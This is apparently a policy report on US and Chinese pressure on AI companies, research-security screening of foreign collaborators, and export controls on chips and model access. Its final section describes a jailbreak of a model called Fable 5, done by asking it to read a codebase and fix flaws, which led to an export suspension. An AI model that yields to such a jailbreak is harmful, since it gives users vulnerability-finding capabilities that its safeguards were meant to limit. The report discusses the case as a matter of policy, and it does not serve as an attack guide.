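Anthropic's refusal has not kept AI out of the two uses it objected to. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had other vendors, and in May the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight companies for classified networks. A company can keep its own model out of a weapon by refusing, but keeping AI out altogether requires a norm that most capable suppliers share. The treatment of Anthropic gives the others a reason not to join one. Some employees disagree with their companies' choice not to join, and staff of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

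### Other ways to press an American company

The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit in May that the Pentagon used the supply chain designation because it had to act quickly and feared "new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a customer who distrusts a product can stop buying it. Axios reports both arguments in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Exclusion from procurement works best against companies that sell to the military or its contractors, since a company with neither kind of customer would lose little.

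The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defense, even if they do not want to sell, and to fill them ahead of other orders. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine or up to a year in prison. The Pentagon routinely uses the law to get ordinary parts and materials ahead of other customers.

Using it to remove the conditions on an AI model would be new. Anthropic could have argued that the government was demanding a different product, because the company had never offered the military a Claude without those two limits. The government could have answered that the limits were only contract terms and that the software would stay the same. That answer would be weaker for a model whose training led it to decline the task, because the company would have to retrain it. Courts did not have to settle the question, since Hegseth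 chose the other threat.

The government can impose export controls, which restrict what a company may supply to foreigners, even on a developer that has never dealt with the Pentagon. In October 2026 Michael called them an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), a summary of his interview with the technology publication The Information. He cited earlier limits on exports of encryption and on foreign nationals' use of a technology. As a recent example, he said that Anthropic refused to withdraw a model after the government found that users could get around its safeguards, and that within two hours the company was under export controls. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted its limits on two Anthropic models,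 Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 30 June after a security review.

Michael's example is a dispute about safety, and asking a developer to withdraw a model with broken safeguards may be reasonable. It suggests how fast officials could use export controls against a company for refusing military work, though it is not evidence that the government has done so. An AI company with customers abroad and foreign engineers at home would find it hard to operate under such controls for long.

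Michael is also a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, where he is responsible for relations with the laboratories and for how they report incidents. A laboratory that finds a serious flaw in its own model may therefore have to report it through a system run by an official who has publicly threatened uncooperative companies with export controls. That could discourage disclosure, although there is no sign yet that any company has withheld a report for this reason.

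### What Chinese law requires

Foreign officials who argue that Chinese companies cannot refuse the state usually cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask organizations and citizens for the help the agencies need. Anyone who obstructs intelligence work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted in serious cases. The law does not specify whether declining a request counts as obstruction.

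It covers only intelligence, which is narrower than military work. A PLA intelligence unit could plausibly use it to ask a laboratory for help with translation software, but it would be a poor fit for a unit that wanted a laboratory to develop a drone swarm.

China's National Defense Law, revised in 2020, applies more directly. It requires citizens and organizations to support national defense and to provide "convenient conditions or other assistance" for military training, combat readiness and operations. This wording is broad enough to cover almost anything. The law's more specific duty on research applies only to organizations that take on a defense research task or a military order, which must deliver work of the required quality. That condition suggests that the law does not oblige every laboratory to accept whatever work the PLA wants.

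China's emergency powers go much further. Under the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, the legislature's standing committee can declare a full or partial mobilization when the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is under threat. Organizations must then carry out the tasks the state gives them. The government can requisition civilian property and assign men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to support the armed forces. The age limits do not apply to specialists with particular skills, who could well include AI engineers. Local governments can force people and companies to comply, and can fine companies that refuse.

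Lawyers disagree about how much the wording matters. In 2018 the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued, in an opinion that the telecommunications company Huawei gave to American regulators, that the intelligence law did not empower officials to order a company to plant hidden access in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that this missed the point because law places few real limits on Chinese authorities in matters they consider important. If officials can press a company without a legal basis, repealing all three laws would not make refusal safe, and the laws are weak evidence of how often officials apply such pressure.

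The United States can also compel companies, and the Defense Production Act, unlike China's mobilization law, does not require a declared emergency. The two countries differ more in what a company can do after receiving an order. Anthropic sued the US government, published its reasons and won part of its case. A Chinese company could try to challenge an order in administrative courts, but those courts answer to the Communist Party, and a dispute over military secrets would probably never become public.

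### The search for refusals in China

Most PLA contracting that outsiders can observe is voluntary, and a laboratory that wants to avoid military work can often ignore the tenders. This differs from the common view, which Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, expressed in the title of her 2018 article *China's AI Giants Can't Say No to the Party*.

Some Chinese companies have publicly distanced themselves from military uses. In October 2022 Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, joined Boston Dynamics and four other companies in pledging not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or help others do so. The signatories said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defense. DJI, the largest maker of small drones, suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 to keep its products out of the fighting. There is no public sign that Beijing punished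 either company.

These statements are weaker than a refusal to work for the PLA. Both companies sell abroad and have commercial reasons to look civilian, and neither has described turning down a Chinese military request. A pledge also does not control what buyers do with the products. In 2024, Chinese soldiers at an exercise in Cambodia displayed rifle-carrying robot dogs that closely resembled Unitree's. Unitree said it did not sell to the military. The Pentagon lists DJI as a Chinese military company, and an American judge upheld the listing in 2025 over DJI's objections.

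Academics have sometimes refused as a group. In April 2018 more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university that had opened a military AI laboratory with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it until it promised not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. KAIST's president gave that promise, and the organizer, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, called off the boycott within a week.

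Press coverage of the letter focused on famous Western signatories such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, so it is a poor guide to whether scholars at Chinese universities signed. Criticizing a South Korean university carries little risk in China, so a Chinese scholar's signature would not show that the same person could criticize Beihang University or the PLA. Nor would a lack of Chinese signatures prove that scholars there were afraid to sign, since Walsh gathered a few dozen names, mostly through professional contacts.

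Some companies probably avoid PLA contracts on principle without saying so, but the records don't show why a company stayed out. It may also lack the certificates, expect to lose to a state-owned rival or, if it has foreign customers, fear American sanctions.

### Freedom to refuse in practice

Chinese businesspeople have reason to fear openly defying the state. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticized China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities had halted the stock market listing of his finance company, Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history. The dispute had nothing to do with the military, and regulators had genuine concerns about Ant's lending. Still, any executive could see what might follow a public quarrel with the state, and officials did not need a law on compulsory assistance to halt the listing.

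In both this case and Anthropic's, a company that had been negotiating with officials suffered soon after its leader criticized them in public. What followed was substantially different, even though the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic remains in force. Ma largely disappeared from view for several months, while Amodei kept giving his side, and a judge examined the government's emails and found that officials had broken the law.

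"Free to refuse" therefore fairly describes an American professor who never applies to DARPA, and Google in 2018, but it fits a large American AI company much less well in 2026. Such a company may refuse a contract term, but it must be able to withstand the consequences, including months of lost business before a court decides. A smaller company might accept the same term without objecting, and outsiders would count it as a willing supplier.

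The evidence on China does not fully support the phrase "compelled to serve." There are no known refusals, but this may be because the PLA rarely asks unwilling laboratories, because laboratories give in when asked, or because they find excuses that officials accept. The best evidence against compulsion would be a Chinese company that turned down a PLA request and kept its other government business, but such a company would have strong reason to keep the refusal secret.

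## How each state screens researchers' foreign partners

A researcher who avoids military work at home may still want to write a paper with someone in the rival country. The Pentagon examines researchers' foreign ties before funding their work, so it does not review Americans who never apply. Chinese universities and officials control travel, meetings and data, and their rules also affect researchers with no military funding.

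### The Pentagon's decision matrix

Officials who award Pentagon grants for fundamental research judge applicants' foreign ties with a table called a decision matrix. The Pentagon published the 2026 edition under its newer name, Department of War (2026). After reviewers select a proposal for a possible award, officials use the matrix to check "covered individuals", the people a university considers essential to the project, such as the principal investigator.

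| Factor | Rules out an award | Calls for mitigation if it occurred in the past five years |
|---|---|---|
| Talent programs | Active participation in a malign foreign talent program | Past participation, or a co-author who participates |
| Funding | Nothing | Money from a country of concern or a "foreign entity of concern" |
| Patents | Nothing | Filing a patent on US-funded work in a country of concern before filing in the United States, or sharing a patent with someone at a listed organization |
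| Listed organizations | Planned joint research with a listed organization or its employees, or funding for them | An affiliation with a listed organization, or a co-author who has one |

The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Mitigation means reducing a risk enough for the project to go ahead. Officials choose the measures case by case, and might ask for extra training or more frequent reports, or tell a researcher to give up a foreign post.

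Governments use talent programs to recruit scientists with money, titles or laboratories. Such a program counts as malign if a country of concern or a listed institution sponsors it and the benefits come with improper terms, such as handing over unpublished results without permission or hiding the arrangement from the scientist's university. The Pentagon names six programs, including China's Thousand Talents Plan, but any other program that fits the definition also counts.

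The funding factor covers money from a "foreign entity of concern," which includes any organization under the jurisdiction of the Chinese government. That seems to cover almost every organization in China. An American who took a small grant from a Chinese company in 2023 to test its chatbot would therefore need mitigation, even if the company had never dealt with the PLA.

The patent factor matters less for safety research, which people mostly share through papers and code. But a professor would still need mitigation if they used US funding to develop a defense against hacking, patented it first in Germany, and left the patent out of the proposal.

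Officials also look for repeated omissions, so hiding a Chinese partner may get a researcher into more trouble than having one. The matrix describes international collaboration as important for fundamental research and requires no mitigation when none of the four factors applies.

### Section 215 and the Pentagon's wider ban

Congress wrote the core of the ban on joint research in Section 215 of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law on defense policy. It bars the Pentagon from funding a university "for the specific purposes of" conducting fundamental research with an institution on the Section 1286 list or with that institution's employees. The list names foreign research institutions that the Pentagon says engage in problematic activity. In the matrix, the Pentagon interprets the ban as covering joint research that the proposal itself identifies.

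Some members of Congress also wanted to ban the researcher's other work with such institutions. A 2024 House bill would have made universities certify every year that a project's leader was not doing any fundamental research with them, according to the Association of American Universities' summary, *FY25 NDAA Research Security Provisions* (2024). Negotiators chose the Senate's narrower wording, which Section 215 extended for a year.

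Congress rejected broader bans again in 2025. McKenzie (2025) reports in *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science* that lawmakers left the SAFE Research Act out of the NDAA. The act would have denied federal grants to researchers with loosely defined "affiliations" with hostile foreign entities. University groups had opposed it, but some accepted a narrower limit. The Association of American Veterinary Medical Colleges (AAVMC, 2025), for example, asked Congress to include the extension that became Section 215.

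Section 215 applies to money for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, although the Pentagon can usually commit research money for two years. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 act by mid-October. The Senate committee's version would extend the limit again, according to the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor.

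If Congress let the limit lapse, most researchers would notice little difference, because the Pentagon has made a wider ban its own policy. In January 2026, its *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* announced a ban on research awards to listed Chinese military companies, more spot checks and a shared database of risk reviews. The policy now bars funding for joint university research with an organization on any of 13 government lists, and for research that uses such an organization's equipment. One list is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which mainly restricts exports. Another is the list of Chinese military companies, which includes the drone maker DJI, so a university could not use a Pentagon grant to work with DJI on testing the robustness of its vision software.

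The assistant secretary for science and technology can waive Section 215 for an individual grant or contract if doing so serves US national security interests. Under the original provision, the Pentagon must then tell the congressional armed services committees within 30 days of the award. The matrix mentions a waiver only for Section 215, so it is unclear whether an official could also excuse joint work with a company such as DJI.

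### The July 2026 list

The Pentagon's fiscal year 2025 list, published on 23 July 2026, names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. Of these, 88 are in mainland China, according to *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China’s top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026). The additions include Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, both members of the C9 League of elite Chinese universities. Kharon, which sells data on sanctions and security risks, notes that the Pentagon began adding civilian universities the year before.

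The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* covers the whole of some universities, such as Shanghai Jiao Tong, but only parts of others. At Huazhong University of Science and Technology, it covers a single defense laboratory. At Tsinghua, it covers only the Center for International Security and Strategy, a policy institute that has held unofficial talks on AI with American experts. It does not cover Tsinghua's computer scientists, although the university has won AI contracts with the PLA. Nankai and Beijing Jiaotong also won such contracts but are not listed.

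### Writing a robustness paper with Shanghai Jiao Tong

Suppose an American professor wants to develop a method for finding hidden triggers, like the orange and black pattern, in drones' vision models, and a researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong has worked on the same problem. How the Pentagon treats their partnership depends on when they work together and who funds the work.

If the professor applies for a Pentagon grant to run the tests with this colleague, the Pentagon cannot fund the project without a waiver, even though they intend to publish everything and the colleague would receive no American money. The professor would also need to drop any plan to run the tests alone on Shanghai Jiao Tong's computers.

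Now suppose the professor proposes to work without the colleague, but the two published a paper together in 2023. The Pentagon had not yet listed Shanghai Jiao Tong then, but reviewers apply the lists in force when they review the proposal. Under the matrix, the paper calls for mitigation if the colleague still works there, but it is not by itself a ground for rejection. A joint paper from early 2020 would fall outside the five-year period.

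The rules are less clear if the professor already has the grant and the colleague suggests a new paper. The matrix is for judging proposals, and its definition of collaboration covers joint research identified in a proposal. The Pentagon's policy forbids spending the grant on such a paper. The professor could probably go ahead if the paper had other funding and was on a separate topic, but it would call for mitigation the next time the professor applied to the Pentagon.

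Such projects can be hard to keep apart. The same doctoral student may work on both, using the same code, and an idea from a video call about one may solve a problem in the other. A professor who is unsure whether the projects are separate enough has good reason to turn the colleague down.

Unless another of the 13 lists covered Tsinghua's computer science department, the ban on joint work would no longer apply if the colleague moved there, even though the method would be just as useful to the PLA.

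Press accounts often confuse these situations. Frontado's article in the South China Morning Post says the list bars Pentagon-funded researchers from collaborating with listed institutions, as if the ban covered everything those researchers do. China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) includes co-authorship among the restricted activities. Kharon describes the ban as applying to all employees of the universities that receive the money, but the ban concerns employees of the listed institutions. The Association of American Universities' *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement* is also slightly wrong. It describes a limit on funding for anyone who receives support from a listed entity, but the test is whether the project involves joint research.

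A professor who read only the introduction to the Pentagon's July list could easily conclude that an old joint paper was disqualifying, and the Pentagon is partly to blame for this confusion. It describes a ban on using funds for any fundamental research "that involves collaboration" with a listed entity. It adds that working with someone affiliated with such an entity "constitutes a compliance risk" and may affect a researcher's eligibility for federal funding.

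### The case for screening

Supporters of screening argue that American taxpayers should not help the PLA develop weapons. In September 2025 the House committee on competition with China reported on Pentagon-funded research published between June 2023 and June 2025. It found about 1,400 papers written with Chinese partners, more than 700 of them with organizations tied to China's defense research and industry, according to the Select Committee on China's *ICYMI* (2026).

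These figures show that such partnerships were common while the Pentagon was already reviewing research risks, but not how much harm resulted. Anyone can read a published paper, including the PLA, so the security risk lies mainly in what a partner learns during the work, such as failed experiments, unpublished code and practical know-how. Pentagon officials worried about know-how in the 1970s for the same reason. A count of papers can't measure what partners learn, and a joint paper doesn't show that Pentagon money went to the Chinese authors, since scientists often combine separate grants. After the committee's report, the Pentagon ordered damage assessments of selected cases, which could be much more informative than the count.

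The evidence on the newly listed universities concerns their links to the Chinese military. Kharon reports that a national laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong worked on hypersonic weapons while the university had joint institutes with American partners. Fudan's microelectronics school describes military-civil fusion as one of its guiding goals, and a chip company that signed a cooperation agreement with Fudan in 2025 has the PLA as a customer. Kharon earns money from screening, so it has an interest in finding such links, but Shanghai Jiao Tong's PLA contracts are public record.

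A university can have military links without misusing American research. The Pentagon says it has "confirmed" that all 130 institutions engage in activities that make misuse more likely, but it has not published its evidence on each one. Emil Michael said that "in many cases" the Pentagon had documented institutions diverting US research funding, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. If that evidence is good, it supports the list more strongly than a university's defense contracts do, but outsiders cannot check it.

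#### The audits of 30 universities

In August 2026 the Department of War ordered 30 American universities, including Harvard, MIT, Cornell and Johns Hopkins, to examine their ties to institutions on the Section 1286 list and to Confucius Institutes (Chinese-funded centers for language and culture) that had been renamed. The universities had to end problematic partnerships and report by 31 August, about two weeks later, or risk losing eligibility for federal research funding. According to Physics World, the Pentagon did not explain how it chose the 30.

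Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the order implied wrongdoing without evidence. The council had helped the government develop the first version of the list, and she said most of its members had since moved away from partnerships with the institutions on it. She also worried that universities would be held liable for partnerships that predated the list (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*, Associated Press).

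The Pentagon announced in October that all 30 audited universities had dealt with the relationships it was concerned about, and that the audits had led to more than 80 "termination-related actions". Some of these actions were precautionary and involved organizations that were not on the list, according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026). *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes them as more than 80 "collaborations" with "Chinese entities of concern", which is a stronger claim than the Pentagon made.

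The audits are evidence that universities still had ties to listed institutions in 2026, a few each on average. The total does not show how many of these ties involved AI, or whether anything valuable leaked through them.

The Pentagon praised seven of the universities for doing more than the minimum, and an assistant secretary said they deserved "immense credit". Universities that want its grants can see that the Pentagon rewards them for cutting ties that its rules allow, whereas nobody praised a university for keeping a harmless partnership.

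The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wants Congress to pass the SIRA Act, which would forbid spending any federal agency's research money on work with organizations that the government has found to pose security risks. If it passed, the professor in the example could no longer use a National Science Foundation grant to pay for the Shanghai Jiao Tong paper.

### Civilian universities on the list

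Denis Simon, of the Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft, told China Daily that listing Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong was "a watershed moment in US science policy". He thinks Washington has become less willing to distinguish elite civilian universities from defense ones. Fred Teng, president of the America China Public Affairs Institute, asked whether the aim was to prevent specific military uses, slow down Chinese science or simply reduce contact. China Daily is a state newspaper and had an incentive to quote critics, but Teng's question is fair, because a list meant to prevent military uses should be much narrower than one meant to slow Chinese science.

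Civilian status no longer keeps a university off the list, as the critics say. Their claim that it proves a university has little to do with the military is less convincing, because Shanghai Jiao Tong is a civilian university with PLA contracts. The published case against Fudan is weaker than the one against Shanghai Jiao Tong, because much of it concerns a chip company and one school's description of its goals.

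The better objection is that the Pentagon listed these universities in full, though its entries for Tsinghua and Huazhong show that it can name a single center or laboratory. If the main concern at Shanghai Jiao Tong is the materials laboratory that worked on hypersonic weapons, a ban on joint work with every medical researcher and AI safety researcher there is hard to justify. The Pentagon might answer that outsiders cannot see where knowledge goes inside a Chinese university, and that a university could easily evade a narrow listing by moving staff. But that answer would apply equally to Tsinghua, where the Pentagon listed only part of the university.

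Simon also expects American universities to become wary of Chinese partners in general, since the Pentagon could list any of them later. Universities' advice to staff suggests he is right. After the July update, the University of Illinois told researchers to use "extreme caution" before starting, continuing or expanding even informal collaborations, although the matrix does not require mitigation for an informal conversation. MeriTalk lists the university's Urbana-Champaign campus among those the Pentagon audited the following month.

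China's commerce ministry called the US sanctions list "baseless smearing" and promised to protect Chinese institutions, according to Reuters' *China says it will defend its research institutions after US sanctions list*.

In 2025, Pentagon official Jason Day said there was an urgent need to understand the effects of research security policies, according to the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025). The Pentagon has since tightened its rules considerably.

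### Permission to travel and meet in China

China has no public equivalent of the decision matrix. Its controls are spread across employers' rules, security laws and data regulations, and a researcher may have to satisfy several of them for one conference.

Staff at Chinese public universities who want to travel abroad for work apply to their university with an invitation and an itinerary, and the university or a higher authority decides. In 2016 the central authorities stopped counting teachers' and researchers' academic trips toward the strict limits on officials' foreign travel. A professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong can therefore routinely attend conferences in California, but only with the employer's consent. American universities often require professors to get approval for travel too, mostly to control expenses and insurance.

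Private trips may also need permission. In October 2024 the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were collecting the passports of more and more public employees, including ordinary staff at schools and universities. The report is fairly strong evidence because it drew on notices from education bureaus in several cities and interviews with employees. It is weaker evidence about AI researchers, since practice varied by place and many of the employees were schoolteachers.

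In 2021, the Ministry of State Security issued regulations requiring organizations it designates as important for counterespionage to brief staff before foreign trips and interview them afterward. The regulations are public, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether a particular AI laboratory is on the ministry's list. A researcher who expects such an interview might discuss published work abroad but avoid mentioning an unfinished result.

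Since 2017, foreign nonprofits have had to register with the police, or file for temporary permission together with a Chinese partner, before running or funding activities in mainland China. Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities come under separate rules, so an American university can hold an AI safety workshop in Beijing more easily than an independent AI safety institute can. The university's Chinese host may still need official approval for an international conference.

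#### The Anti-Espionage Law

China's revised Anti-Espionage Law took effect on 1 July 2023. The older law focused on state secrets and intelligence. The revision extended the definition of espionage to obtaining, or illegally providing, for a foreign organization or individual, other documents, data, materials or items "related to national security and interests", a phrase the law does not define.

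Even an unclassified document about a safety finding can fall into the new category. The state secrets law at least has a procedure for deciding what is secret. A Chinese researcher who privately tells an American colleague about a weakness in a delivery drone's vision model cannot be certain that officials will consider the weakness unrelated to national security, especially if the police use the same drone.

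State security officers can inspect the electronic devices of people they suspect of espionage. The ministry can also temporarily stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if it believes they may harm national security or cause major losses to national interests while abroad. It does not have to suspect the person of a crime.

The law clearly grants these powers, but its text doesn't show how often officials use them on scientists. Prosecutions are a poor guide too, because courts hear espionage cases in secret. In July 2025 a Beijing court sentenced an employee of Astellas, a Japanese drug company, to three and a half years in prison for espionage. China has released few details, so foreign visitors cannot easily tell what to avoid.

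### Sending data abroad

China requires organizations to pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, its internet regulator, before they send "important data" abroad. Important data is data that could endanger national security, the economy or public health if leaked or misused.

The regulator relaxed the system in March 2024. Data from academic cooperation no longer needs an assessment if it contains no personal information or important data. Organizations may assume their data is not important unless officials have notified them or published a rule that covers it. The Shanghai Jiao Tong colleague could probably send the American professor test results from a public set of aerial pictures without asking the regulator, though the university would still conduct a secrecy review before publication.

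Footage from real vehicles is harder to share. Since October 2021, China's rules on car data have classed video of a vehicle's surroundings as important data if it shows faces or license plates. Information about traffic near military sites is also covered. If the two researchers wanted to test their method on recordings from driverless taxis in Shanghai, they would need a security assessment, or the Chinese side would have to remove the sensitive parts first. They could also leave the recordings in China and exchange only the model's error rates, but then the American could not check the Chinese half of the experiment.

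Under national rules from 2018, Chinese scientists who need to give data from government-funded research to a foreign journal must first submit it to their own institution. This requirement gives the institution a chance to object before foreign reviewers see the data, but it does not forbid publication.

These published rules are the best available evidence of how China screens researchers' foreign partners. The Anti-Espionage Law is vaguely worded, but the 2024 exemption gives academics something definite to rely on. It also shows that China sometimes loosens its controls.

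### Reported travel limits on AI staff

The evidence for special limits on AI experts comes mainly from journalists' unnamed sources. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared the travelers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain them and use them as bargaining chips. There was no outright ban, but people who traveled anyway had to report their plans beforehand and, after returning, describe whom they had met.

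Two weeks later, The Information reported tighter limits at the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was reportedly holding some research staff's passports to restrict their travel.

Neither account is based on a published order. Both are plausible, since public-sector employers in China already hold employees' passports and the law allows exit bans, but neither shows how many people the limits affected or how long they lasted. The Journal's account concerns prominent people, and ordinary researchers' experience may differ. DeepSeek could also have held passports because it feared losing trade secrets or staff to foreign rivals, with or without pressure from officials.

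If the reports are accurate, some of the Chinese engineers who know most about how advanced models fail have trouble meeting American safety researchers in person, even when their work is unconnected to the PLA. University researchers who study robustness are probably freer to travel but may never have worked on such models.

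## Export controls on AI knowledge and models

Export law in the United States and China determines whether researchers need permission to send each other a draft, code or a trained model, even if they have never taken military funding. The American rules mostly exempt open science. China has restricted exports of some AI technology since 2020, and in October 2026 it proposed restricting much more.

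### What counts as an export in American law

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use goods, software and technology. The regulations define "technology" as the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A chip's blueprint and an engineer's explanation of it over the phone are both technology in this sense.

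BIS keeps a control list of sensitive items, many of which it defines by technical thresholds. Whether a listed item needs a license depends on its destination, recipient and intended use. Unlisted items covered by the regulations, including most machine-learning code and know-how, fall into a catch-all category called EAR99. Exporters can usually send these items to China without a license.

An export can also take place inside the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows a Chinese colleague the design of a controlled chip, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The rule covers technology and source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not the compiled version that a computer runs. It doesn't apply to US permanent residents or refugees. For other foreign nationals, BIS looks at their most recent citizenship or permanent residency,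 so it treats an engineer who was born in Shanghai and later became Canadian as Canadian.

### Published work and fundamental research

Most academic AI research falls outside these regulations because of two exclusions. One covers anything published, meaning that the public can obtain it, for example from a journal, an open conference or a website, and share it freely. The other covers technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish.

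The regulations define fundamental research much as the 1985 directive does, but add that the researchers must not have accepted limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons. Unlike the directive, the regulations do not require federal funding, so scientists at an AI company can use the exclusion for work they are free to publish.

A team whose restricted DARPA award requires the agency's approval to publish cannot claim the fundamental research exclusion until it gets that approval. In the meantime, export rules apply to what the team tells foreign colleagues, including students in the same laboratory. This will rarely matter for EAR99 results, which are not on the control list, but sharing listed results with a Chinese student may require a license.

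The exclusion covers the results of research but not its inputs. If a chip company lends a university a controlled design for a security study, the university may be free to share its findings but not the design.

The export rules explicitly protect joint authors. They treat a manuscript, dataset or algorithm as published when someone sends it to a co-author, editor or conference organizer and intends it to become public if accepted. This applies even if the co-author is foreign or works in China.

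### Writing with an institution on the Entity List

The Entity List names foreign organizations to which exports need a license. For most Chinese entries, the requirement covers everything subject to the regulations, including EAR99 items. A laptop that an American could mail to most addresses in Beijing without a license would need one if it were going to a listed university.

Several listed institutions publish on AI safety. In 2001, Commerce added Beihang University, whose researchers have designed car camouflage that misleads image-recognition models. In 2020, it added 360, a security company that has studied flaws in language-model software. In 2025, it added the model developer Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute whose staff have worked on aligning language models.

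None of these entries forbids Americans from writing papers with the institution's staff. Suppose an American and a Beihang researcher want to test defenses against the camouflage. They can discuss published work, exchange drafts and co-author the paper. The American can also accept Beihang's code and data, because the list restricts exports, not imports. But the American needs a license to ship Beihang a drone or a graphics card for the experiments. Sending Beihang a confidential test suite that belongs to the American's employer also requires a license, even if the employer could send it to an unlisted Chinese university without one.

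An American researcher may still lose a grant over a lawful paper, because the Pentagon uses both the Entity List and its own Section 1286 list to restrict what it funds.

Another rule bars Americans from knowingly supporting military-intelligence users in China and several other countries, even if they export nothing and their help involves no controlled item. An American who advised a PLA intelligence unit on making its translation model more reliable could break this rule using only textbook knowledge.

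A partner's absence from the Entity List is weak evidence that it has no military ties. In June 2026 the Commerce Department held off on adding more than a hundred Chinese companies to the list, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion center. If the department adds them later, Americans already working with those companies will need licenses for deliveries that are legal today.

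### Model weights and rented computing power

The Biden administration created the first American control aimed at trained models in January 2025, just before it left office. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes new license requirements for the weights of closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a model is closed if its developer keeps them private. The control applied to closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

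Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, which it never enforced. The text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026, according to a review by the law firm Miller & Chevalier. BIS removed most of it, including the classification for model weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

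The November rule was mainly about remote access to AI chips. American exporters already needed a license to send the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in another country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now also requires exporters to get a license to send such chips to any data center that they know will supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. If a data center takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a license. Centers that already had such customers must get one by mid-February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use.

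The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores almost 16,000, and the threshold equals about 760 of these chips. A university team testing a drone's vision model needs a tiny fraction of that, but a laboratory studying how the largest models behave during training could easily need more.

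The rule may also affect small users. The threshold applies to the combined computing power at one data center or several linked ones, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies send BIS comments on both the threshold and how computing power is added up. If BIS counts all of a center's Chinese customers together, an operator might turn away a laboratory that wants forty chips because another tenant already rents 750. It is also unclear whether universities count as customers under the rule. BIS refers to "companies" in its summary but to "an entity" in its explanation, which includes a university. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

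BIS justifies the rule by the danger that rented chips could be used to train models for weapons development, espionage or cyberattacks. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which suggests that the White House was closely involved. The rule attaches the license to the chips and does not declare that renting them out is an export. For years, BIS had advised cloud companies that using a computer remotely is not by itself an export of that computer.

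### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the Commerce Department took a much broader approach to remote access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that an order received on 12 June required the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for all its customers.

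A US official confirmed that the order exists, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, which calls it the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog identifies it as an "is informed" notice, which BIS uses to tell one exporter that a particular export now needs a license. These notices take effect without publication or public comment.

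According to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, from the security news site HEAL Security, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which cited two legal bases: a power to control emerging technologies under a 2018 law, and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military-intelligence users. The regulation is an odd basis for denying a British engineer at Anthropic access to the company's own model. The 2018 law fits better because it allows temporary controls on technology essential to national security.

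Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The company argued that no developer can yet prevent all jailbreaks and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt new releases across the industry.

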